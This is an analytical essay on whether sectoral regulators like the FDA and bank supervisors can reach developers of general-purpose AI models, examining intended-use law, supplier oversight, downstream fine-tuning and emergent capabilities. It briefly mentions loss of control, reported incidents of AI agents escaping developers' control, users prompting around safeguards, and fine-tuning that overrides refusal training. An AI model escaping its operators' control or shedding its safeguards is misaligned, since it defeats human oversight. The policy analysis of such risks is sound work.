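# The argument that frontier and general-purpose AI risks fit no sectoral regulator

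## What the argument claims and what would test it

Governments mostly regulate dangerous activities by industry, with separate agencies for medicines, aircraft and banks. Since 2023 a number of researchers have argued that this arrangement cannot handle the gravest risks of general-purpose AI models, which can do many unrelated tasks and which companies can build into many products. They say the danger either arises at the company that trains the model, before anyone has chosen a use for it, or spreads across too many fields for an agency responsible for only one. They conclude that some public body should have powers over the developers themselves. They worry most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability so far.

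A sectoral regulator is a public body whose powers cover one industry, product class or kind of activity. The standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company cannot sell a new drug until it has been tested and the FDA has approved it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and even an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights. Bank supervisors license firms and can revoke their licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites all three industries as examples where a company needs the government's permission before it does something risky.

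Each of these agencies has a jurisdictional trigger, a fact that must hold before a statute gives the agency power over someone. The triggers here are wanting to market a drug, fly a plane, or take deposits. A company that does none of these things can ignore all three agencies, however dangerous its other business may be.

Sectoral rules already make up a fair share of AI governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 101 instruments, of which 25 govern a single field such as finance, health or elections and contain AI provisions. All 25 come from ten of the jurisdictions, while the other ten use only general AI instruments. The study describes a trade-off in sectoral rules, which reach companies through a relationship older than general-purpose AI but are also limited by it. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use a chatbot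 because it already supervises the bank, but it has no such relationship with the company that trained the underlying model.

### From the developer to the user

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers to users. Most of the dispute about regulators concerns the later stages. An upstream developer trains the general-purpose model. A downstream developer modifies someone else's model, for instance by further training, to build its own product. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses an AI system in its own work, and the user is the person who interacts with the system directly.

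Suppose an upstream developer trains a large language model on text from much of the internet. A software company trains it further on clinical notes and sells a tool that drafts discharge letters. A hospital buys the tool and a doctor uses it. Health regulators may well have authority over the tool and the hospital, but the upstream developer sold access to a text model and may never have dealt with a health regulator. A bank also uses the same model to answer customers, and a student uses it for help with chemistry homework.

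The student's case matters because there may be no company between the developer and the student. Anderljung and colleagues observed that developers often release models through a public chatbot, an interface for programmers, or a free download of the model, none of which belongs to a sector.

Older AI systems mostly did one job, which their makers knew. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that the developer of a hiring or credit-scoring system often built it together with the customer, so both could foresee the likely harms. A general-purpose developer cannot foresee many of the final uses, and the company that adapts the model need not know how the original was made. After the adaptation, nobody can cleanly separate the two companies' work to see whose caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses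 upstream developers, who keep control over the systems they release and are few enough to have great market power. But liability usually depends on foreseeable harm (courts do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone, for example), so these developers are harder to hold liable.

In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it. No customer or hospital is involved, and the use does not appear to fall within any sector.

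### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Uses trigger the powers of sectoral regulators, so upstream developers fall outside those powers.
2. Nobody can assign a model's dangerous capabilities to a sector in advance.
3. Some risks, above all biological weapons uplift and loss of control, cross every sector or precede every sector.
4. So governments need a body with powers over developers.

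Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with the other tools available. Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside the limits set by its developer or operator and they cannot promptly stop it.

The premises are different kinds of claims, and different evidence would refute them. Premise 1 is a legal claim that anyone can check against the statutes, and a legislature could make it false next year. Premise 2 is a claim about forecasting. It relies on emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear in a model although its developer neither aimed at them nor predicted them. Premise 2 would fail if developers could reliably forecast that their next model would be dangerous in virology and harmless elsewhere, because lawmakers could then assign that model to whichever agency knows virology.

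Premise 3 would still hold, at least in part, but it makes two separate claims, that some risks cross sectors and that others arise before a model is used in any sector. If a risk crosses sectors, several agencies may each be responsible for part of it, and better coordination might be enough. Coordination can't address the second kind of risk, because no agency is responsible for it. If a model escapes its developer's control during internal deployment, for example, there has been no sale and no patient or depositor, so it is hard to see which agency's authority would apply.

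The model-level regulator in premise 4 is a public body with powers over the developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. Something must also trigger those powers. Use-based rules apply because of what someone uses an AI system for, model-based rules because of a property of the model, and entity-based rules because of a property of the company that builds it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of each. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated AI systems that make decisions affecting access to things like banking or jobs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The paper's own sample text covers any company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A model-level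 regulator could use either of the last two triggers, so despite its name it need not look only at models.

### The statement of 2023

The argument got its first full statement from Anderljung and colleagues. The paper lists 24 contributors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and others at universities and think tanks, with a note that not all of them endorse every claim. It deals with models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The models of 2023, it conceded, did not yet appear to have them. It was a case for preparing early. (By October 2026 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* could mention, as background, security incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control.)

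The paper's argument rests on three problems. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly, though the paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute this. The paper also argues that users keep finding new abilities after release, which would be a concern even without sudden jumps. For example, asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems, and giving it a search engine or a calculator can have a similar effect.

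The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on facts the developer never sees, such as whether the copy a model writes is for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Another difficulty is the "proliferation problem". Many more people could misuse a model than could make one, because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time and running one cost vastly less. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within a week people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. Someone can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

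Anderljung and colleagues concluded that sectoral rules "can be valuable" but would probably miss some of the gravest and most far-reaching risks. They reasoned that nobody knows quite what a model can do or who will end up with it, so the harm may come from people outside any regulated sector, such as terrorists, whom a regulator of hospitals or power stations doesn't oversee. They wanted rules for frontier models to sit beside sectoral rules as one part of a wider policy, so the paper doesn't support the claim that sectoral regulation is useless.

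CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, defends a version of the argument, as does *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which applies it to Britain. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also defend a version in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* and want a new expert agency. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* backs that position. Wang and colleagues oppose targeting regulation at the model except in narrow cases of severe risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large developers as companies, partly because they doubt that use-based rules can handle frontier risks.

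### A strong reading and a weak one

"No sectoral regulator fits" can mean that no existing body has any power over these risks (the strong reading), or that none has the power, duty and knowledge to act at the point where someone could best reduce them (the weak reading).

The strong reading is false, at least in the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to its newest models. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) had identified several powers of this sort. The government had already used one of them, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to demand reports from AI companies on training runs, security measures and test results.

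A defender could answer that an export control office is not a sectoral regulator, since its powers do not depend on what anyone uses the model for. That answer is fair and protects premise 1, but it does not support the strong reading, which was about all existing bodies.

The weak reading holds up better. LawAI asked whether existing powers could together provide a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models and the hardware behind them, and its short answer was "no". The June 2026 episode also fits this reading quite well. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An agency may have the power to step in without being required to use it.

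The weak reading can be too easy to satisfy, though, because almost any agency falls short of the best point of intervention if the person making the argument chooses that point. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify the particular harm first and then the actor best placed to prevent it, and they warn that interventions further upstream are blunter. That actor might be the employer in the case of a biased hiring tool, but it is surely the developer when a model is stolen. The weak reading therefore needs testing one risk at a time, and it could be true of some risks and false of others.

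### Why premise 4 needs more than a gap

If premises 1 to 3 are all true, they show that the law has a gap, but not that a model-level regulator is the way to close it, because a legislature could instead amend existing statutes. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that lawmakers do this urgently for narrow models, such as one built to find toxic compounds, where existing law doesn't clearly cover them. They took no view on whether a new agency or an existing one should supervise frontier models.

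One missing premise is that piecemeal amendment would fail or work worse. Premise 2 gives this some support, because an amendment that extends an agency's reach to a particular hazard has to name the hazard, and if capabilities arrive unannounced, the amendment will tend to come after them. A legislature could avoid this by writing the amendment broadly, so that the agency may examine any frontier model for any severe risk, but the agency would then be a model-level regulator. That makes much of the dispute over whether to use a new agency or an existing one less important. The bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, as CNA describes it, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. This would satisfy premise 4 as stated above without a new agency.

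Expertise is separate from legal power. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists three ways to supply expertise: train people in existing institutions, set up specialised institutions, or partner with outside experts.

The other missing premise is that measures elsewhere in the chain would not be enough. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and this works whichever model the customer consulted. Anderljung and colleagues favoured such screening as a complement to rules for developers. Someone who thinks screening alone could be enough for biological risk can accept premises 1 and 2, and much of premise 3, and still deny premise 4 for that risk.

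### Four questions for any authority

The weak reading is too general to check against a statute, but four narrower questions make it possible to check the claim for a given authority and risk.

Whether a sectoral regulator has authority over a model's developer depends on what triggers its jurisdiction. A bank supervisor can question a bank about its chatbot and perhaps learn something about the model that way, but this falls well short of power over the company that trained it.

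One test is whether a sectoral regulator can act before harm occurs. Licensing applies beforehand, while fines and lawsuits come afterwards, though the threat of them may still deter. The timing matters most when the harm is irreversible. For example, a developer cannot recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them.

One test is whether a regulator can require a change. Under the Defense Production Act, developers reported to the government what they had found in their tests. The power to collect information is useful, but it does not by itself let an official order a stronger safeguard or stop a release.

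One test is whether an agency understands the hazard. It can fail if its staff know pathogens but have never tested a language model, or if they can test models but could not tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a harmless one. Anderljung and colleagues warned that industry can more easily capture a regulator that is short of expertise.

For each question, it also matters whether the statute requires the agency to act or only allows it to, because the weak reading is about duty as well as power. If one existing body met the test in all four questions and had a duty to act, that would refute the weak reading for that risk. Four agencies that each met the test in one question would not be enough, unless something made them act together.

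## How sectoral powers are triggered and why upstream developers fall outside them

Premise 1 is easiest to test on one agency. The FDA is a good choice because it has applied its power over medical devices to software for years, and people already ask chatbots many medical questions.

### The intended-use test

Under US law, an instrument, machine or similar article is a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Components and accessories count too. A phone camera is not a medical device. If a company sells the same camera with software that it claims can spot a cancerous mole, it is selling a medical device, even though the camera takes the same pictures.

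The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (the eCFR is the online code of US federal regulations) defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design, and the way the company distributes it. Sidley's *Five ways FDA's new final rule on intended use* (2021), a law firm's guide, gives a longer list of possible evidence, including internal company documents, directions to the sales force, well-known uses and abuses of the product, and claims that the company never made in public.

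Under the regulation, a company's knowledge that customers use its product for a purpose it has never advertised can be evidence of intent. If the FDA has already authorised a device, or exempted it from notification before sale, the maker's knowledge alone that health professionals use it in some other way does not create a new intended use. This exception does not cover a company that has never taken a device through the FDA's process.

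Courts have interpreted intended use more narrowly than this wording suggests. Writing about an older version of the rule, the National Law Review reported that courts had decided intended use from the claims a manufacturer made to promote its product, except in a few cases with unusual facts.

Device makers normally have to register with the FDA, but the eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* excuses two groups that look rather like upstream developers. The first is makers of components who would not otherwise have to register. The second is makers of general-purpose articles, such as chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, provided that trained people generally know what the articles are for and nobody labels or promotes them for medical uses. A language model fits this second exemption less well than laboratory equipment does, because even its developer doesn't know everything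 people can use it for. Both exemptions remove only the duty to register and don't take a component outside the definition of a device.

If a seller intends an article for uses its supplier did not intend, the seller must provide labelling for those uses. The legal burden of a medical use therefore tends to fall on the company that chose that use. In AI, this is usually the downstream developer rather than the upstream one.

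### Decision support and wellness software

In 2016 Congress took some health software out of the device definition altogether. The agency's current reading of one of these exclusions is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To qualify, software must meet all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
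- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The discharge-letter tool in the earlier example might well not be a device. The FDA's examples of software that need not be a device include a function that helps professionals assemble discharge papers. The FDA may therefore have no device powers over the tool, let alone over the developer of the underlying model. If the software company adds a function that reads the patient's chest X-ray, however, that function is a device.

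A small change in software's purpose can determine whether a regulator oversees it. The FDA does not plan to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does plan to oversee the same software if the software predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to check the reasoning.

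Independent review is the hardest condition for products built on someone else's model to meet. The FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on and what the clinical studies found. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and the developer tells doctors that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The program is still a device, partly because doctors cannot see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, and so cannot judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

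A downstream developer that rents a general-purpose model may know far less than that about its training data. Its ignorance could make its product a device, which gives the FDA power over the downstream developer and leaves the upstream developer, who has the information, where it was. (The guidance isn't binding, and companies may satisfy the statute some other way.)

The FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as cutting unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), reads it as keeping many of the agency's existing policies and making no fundamental deregulatory shift. The statute also lets the health secretary return an excluded function to FDA oversight, after public comment, if the secretary finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

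This exclusion covers only software for health professionals. In the FDA's view, software that supports or makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. The developer of a consumer product therefore needs another argument for avoiding device regulation, usually that the product is for wellness.

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not plan to examine low-risk products that companies intend only for general wellness, such as managing sleep, stress or weight. A company may mention a chronic disease if its claim is only about healthy living, for instance that good sleep "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes. The policy does not cover a product if the company claims it treats an anxiety disorder, or if it gives treatment guidance meant to direct someone's medical care.

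### A general chatbot and a clinical product

Suppose someone asks a general chatbot whether her chest pain is serious, and it tells her to take an antacid and wait. This looks like a recommendation to a patient, and it's hard to call it wellness advice. If the developer intended the chatbot for this use, it is a device, and the exclusion for professional software does not apply. But the developer will say it did not intend this use.

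OpenAI took roughly that position when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The service lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the company described it as a support for medical care and specifically not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA might regulate a product designed for those purposes.

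I would not treat the disclaimer as the end of the matter. 

The regulation allows the FDA to consider a product's design, and a feature for connecting medical records is some evidence of a medical purpose. The FDA can also consider what a company knows about how people use its product, and OpenAI claims that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. But many of those questions must be about recipes or running shoes, and courts have mostly expected a promotional claim. So for consumer chatbots, premise 1 depends on how the FDA and the courts read the word "intended", and they could read it more broadly without a new statute.

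Even a broad reading of device law would let the FDA review only part of what the model can do. When a product has several functions, the FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function. It could ask whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice about chest pain, but it would have little legal reason to ask whether the same model can help someone break into a power station.

The clinical product is a simpler case. If a downstream developer adapts the model to read chest X-rays and draft reports for radiologists, it has built a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence from that company. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports. That status speeds up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the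 product.

The FDA has noticed that its trigger fits these products badly. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks open-ended inputs and variable outputs make a product's intended use harder to confine, and that a conversation can drift from giving information to directing action. It is also considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes the software's advice to a patient any less directive.

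National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many generative AI medical devices rely on another company's model, which that company may update after the device reaches the market. A device maker could test its product thoroughly and then find that the underlying model has changed.

None of this amounts to a new power over upstream developers. The FDA expects to keep its approach based on risk and intended use, and formal guidance is still to come. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which draws on feedback from companies that supply general-purpose models, urges the agency not to use "device" for functions outside the statutory definition. It was one of hundreds of comments that the FDA had received by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative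 AI in medtech?*

### One model in four products

Other sectors have different triggers but follow a similar pattern. Suppose a clinical tool, a lender's loan-decision system, a car's voice assistant and a plain chatbot, all in the United States, use the same model. In long passages, the model sometimes overlooks the word "no", so it can turn "no allergy to penicillin" into an allergy and "no missed payments" into missed payments.

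| Product | Regulator | Party it can order to act | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical tool that reads scans and records | FDA | The maker of the tool | Instructions to the model, checks on its output, warnings, the choice of model |
| Loan decisions | The bank's supervisor | The bank | Which decisions the model informs, human review, the choice of supplier |
| Voice assistant in a car | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The car maker, and in some cases a maker of parts | Which controls the assistant can reach, a recall or software update |
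| Plain chatbot | No sectoral regulator, though the Federal Trade Commission has general consumer-protection powers | Nobody, under sectoral law | Nothing by sectoral order, although the developer could retrain the model |

The chatbot's developer is the only party in the table that can repair the model itself, and the only one that no sectoral regulator can order to act. The other three can work around the fault. For example, the bank might have an employee reread every application that the model marks down for missed payments, which would protect the bank's customers but not the hospital's patients.

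An upstream developer can bring itself under sectoral powers. US vehicle safety law covers makers of equipment as well as makers of cars, so it might apply to a developer that supplied a model specifically for use in vehicles. Likewise, a developer that promoted its model to hospitals for diagnosis would provide good evidence that it intended the model for that use. Developers stay outside these powers by selling a general product and leaving others to choose how to use it, which is how they normally do business.

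### Why the deployer may be unable to fix the fault

A legislature could respond by putting heavier duties on deployers. A hospital might have to test every AI system before use, monitor it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. These duties would do some good, but requiring deployers to fix a fault would achieve little when they cannot get at its cause.

A deployer usually uses a commercial model through an interface. When the model goes wrong, the deployer can rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the answers, have a person check them or switch the system off, but it cannot inspect the weights. Without the training data, it cannot tell whether bad documents caused the fault, and without the developer's test results, it may not know that the developer had already seen the same problem. A deployer that downloads an open model has the weights, but it may still lack the data, the test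 results and anyone who knows how to use them.

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) is an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Brown argues that some companies that supply services directly to customers, particularly small ones, will not have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. They need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them.

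In Brown's medical example, a developer sells a tool that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays and includes another company's voice-recognition model so that doctors can dictate comments. Britain's medicines and devices regulator assesses the whole tool. The models inside it come with documents describing their data and behaviour, which the companies can show to other regulators on request. The medical regulator never has to supervise the voice-recognition company, but the arrangement depends on that company writing the documents honestly and handing them over.

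Suppose 300 deployers use the same faulty model, and each must find the fault separately, with an independent 95% chance of catching it. On average, 300 × 0.05 = 15 of them will miss it. The chance that all 300 catch it is 0.95^300, or about 2 in 10 million. For even odds that all 300 catch it, each would need about a 99.8% chance.

Having the developer check instead of the deployers would not reduce the average number of deployers exposed. If the developer makes a single check with the same 0.95 chance of success, it misses the fault one time in twenty and exposes all 300 deployers, which again averages 15. Having both check is much better than relying on either alone. If the developer's check and the deployers' checks are independent, the average falls to 0.75.

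The developer's advantage is in repairing faults. If 300 deployers check independently, at least one is almost certain to notice the fault. If that deployer reports it and the developer corrects the model, the other 299 are protected even if they missed it, though those running their own copies would have to install the correction. So the calculation is a better argument for making developers accept reports and fix faults than for removing duties from deployers.

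The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Deployers may read the same documentation and run the same standard tests, and so tend to miss the same things. The average could still be 15, but it might come from a few disasters in which nearly every deployer misses the fault.

Some faults are easier for the organisation using a model to find and fix than for the developer. Suppose a hospital's drug charts use "MS" for morphine sulphate, and the model reads it as multiple sclerosis, which would be reasonable in most other places. The developer has never seen the charts and has no particular reason to test for the problem, while a pharmacist at the hospital might spot it on the first morning. The hospital can also fix it by giving the model a list of local abbreviations. A regulator that watched only the developer would probably miss this fault, and ordering the developer to retrain the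 model would be a clumsy remedy.

### Financial supervisors can reach suppliers

Finance supplies the best counterexample to premise 1. Banks have long outsourced important work, and legislatures have let supervisors follow it to the supplier.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar services that other companies perform for banks. A federal banking agency can regulate and examine such a service as if the bank were performing it on its own premises. A model that sorts loan files for a bank plausibly fits this description, and the agency could then ask the supplier about its controls, security and testing for that service. But the power applies to the work done for the bank, and using it to examine everything else the model can do would be a stretch.

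Britain's critical third parties regime goes further. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to the financial sector, require information, commission expert reviews and direct the supplier to do or stop doing something. The regime's rules took effect in January 2025 and require designated suppliers to report incidents and test how they would cope with severe disruption.

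The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which also began to apply that month, works more indirectly. European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, and a lead overseer can then demand documents, investigate and inspect. It can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but it can only recommend changes. If the supplier declines to make them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

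Regulators had barely used these powers on AI developers as such by the start of 2026. The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are companies that also develop AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the government had yet to designate anyone, and pressed it to designate important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. Both situations may have changed by late 2026. American examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether bank examiners have looked at an AI developer.

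Financial regulators have good reason to care about shared models. *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020) warned that widespread use of deep learning could make the financial system more uniform and more fragile. If many firms rely on the same data or few models, they may make the same mistake at the same time. The system could then be exposed even if each bank had sensible controls. The calculation above misses this risk because it assumes independence. Gensler and Bailey also thought that existing financial regulation would probably not be enough to address the risk.

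Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. An upstream developer falls outside sectoral powers unless it supplies a sector whose law also covers suppliers, as the law does in finance. A legislature could copy this arrangement for hospitals or power companies without creating a model-level regulator. But a developer with no important financial customers would remain out of reach, and so, most likely, would a model that a developer uses only internally. Financial supervisors would also still be concerned mainly with the health of the financial system. Their job might require them only to check that a developer had a good plan for an outage, even if its model was helping people design pathogens.

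### Downstream developers can change the risk

The upstream developer can fix the model for everyone, so it has so far seemed the natural company to regulate. But other companies can change the model after its release, which complicates the case for regulating the developer.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe two ways a downstream developer can increase risk. It can make the model more capable, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools, or it can weaken the upstream developer's safety features. For example, an upstream developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a downstream developer could override that training. Williams and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that further training can compromise a model's safety even when the people doing it don't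 intend this.

Wang and colleagues described this problem, in which neither company knows enough about the other's work. If the discharge-letter tool invents a dose, it may be impossible to tell which company's work caused the error.

Sectoral law covers some downstream developers. A company that builds an X-ray reader has chosen a medical use, so the FDA can regulate it. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result online has not chosen a sector and so, like the upstream developer, does not trigger any sectoral regulator's powers. Rules aimed only at upstream developers would also miss the hobbyist, unless they required the original developer to guard against such changes.

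Williams and colleagues consider regulating downstream developers directly, but these developers are numerous and varied, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and a broad regime would be expensive for them. Requiring upstream developers to restrict what others can do to their models would keep the number of regulated companies small. However, upstream developers might restrict too much, and a regulator could be unable to step in when the restrictions fail. Governments could instead rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules, but these may not be enough.

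They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers, and covering downstream changes in any rules governments impose on upstream developers. Direct duties on downstream developers would come later, and only for those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible to the extent that upstream restrictions work. An upstream developer cannot recall released weights, so its duties for open models would have to apply before release.

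To address the same problem, Brown recommends that regulators require companies to pass critical information along the supply chain, with ways for those harmed to seek redress at each stage. A sectoral regulator could impose part of this by rejecting any product whose maker cannot document the model inside it. The upstream developer would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, though perhaps a weak one if hospitals make up little of its sales.

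## Why dangerous capabilities cannot be assigned to a sector in advance

A legislature can tell the FDA to prepare for software that reads X-rays because it knows companies are building it. Premise 2 is that nobody can give the same instruction about the next general-purpose model, because its new abilities aren't known in advance. If the model turns out to have a new ability in virology, the health agencies should have started hiring people and writing tests a year earlier, and if the ability is in breaking into computers, the regulators of banks and power grids should have done so. An agency that first hears of the ability on release day can't start preparing until that day.

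Anderljung and colleagues' account of the unexpected capabilities problem rested partly on sudden jumps in ability, which other researchers dispute. The claim that dangerous capabilities cannot be assigned to a sector in advance depends less on that dispute than one might expect.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks that test such an ability, scores stay near chance as developers add computing power, until at some size they climb well above it. In one of the paper's examples, smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly add three-digit numbers, while larger versions could. Wei and colleagues said that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from small models.

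They didn't claim that every ability behaves this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), which quotes them, notes that many abilities improve smoothly with size and some never appear at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came mostly from how researchers had scored the answers. Many tests gave a point for an exactly correct answer and nothing for a near miss, so a model that got four of a sum's five digits right scored the same as one that got none. Most of the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how accuracy can jump while the probability that a model assigns to each correct word, or piece of a word, improves smoothly and predictably.

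Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

| Success rate for each step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The left-hand column improves gradually, while the right-hand column goes from almost never to usually. At the 0.80 stage, someone who ran the whole task 50 times would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and might well report that the model couldn't do it. Real systems can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so their numbers will differ, but long tasks with many ways to fail should show something like this pattern.

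*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) answers Schaeffer and colleagues by arguing that some of the smooth scores do not measure ability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. That looks like a large improvement, yet neither model's answers depend on the question. A model's score could therefore improve smoothly just because it guesses more cautiously. On scores that the paper treats as sounder, some abilities still have a tipping point.

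Other evidence doesn't depend on the score in the same way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that some jumps remain when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The runs fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

### What researchers can forecast

The computing power used to train a model predicts its overall error fairly well. Predictions of how it will do on a particular task are much less reliable, according to work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). One reason is that developers train models further after the main run, which often brings out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely. A regulator that knew only how much computing power a company had bought would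 therefore not know much about what the model could do.

Some forecasts of specific abilities succeed. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2024) had small models attempt the same problems very many times. This let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, and then extend the trend to a larger model. The method is a sensible remedy when an evaluator sees no successes in 50 attempts.

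Howe (2026) makes a more ambitious attempt in the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and tracked when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A simpler component, which lets the model look back at the previous word, forms first. The order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The component typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the run.

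Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking back one word was useful for another reason, the same component gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the models could not acquire the ability. A stricter signal, which combined the component with other evidence about the mechanism, gave no false alarms.

Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. For premise 2, this limit matters more than the high correlation. Researchers can use the method to predict when an ability will appear if they already know which ability to look for and what precedes it inside the network. But an agency deciding whether to hire virologists or software engineers needs to know which abilities will appear. The warning also appears during the training run, so a regulator learns of it only if the developer passes it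 on.

### Smooth curves can still surprise a regulator

The emergence dispute is about whether capabilities improve abruptly or smoothly as models scale. Premise 2 depends on a separate question, whether anyone can foresee the hazard.

An abrupt change can be foreseeable. Water freezes suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer and a weather forecast can predict roughly when a pond will freeze. If a dangerous capability always appeared at a known level of some measurable quantity, an agency could prepare as the quantity approached that level, even if the change was sudden.

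A gradual change can also surprise everyone. In the 20-step example, suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will complete each step with probability 0.97, give or take 0.02. That is a good forecast by most standards, but it puts the chance of completing the whole task anywhere between 36% and 82%. A legislature would presumably treat a model at 36% quite differently from one at 82%. The forecaster also had to choose the task and divide it into steps, so somebody must already have thought of the danger.

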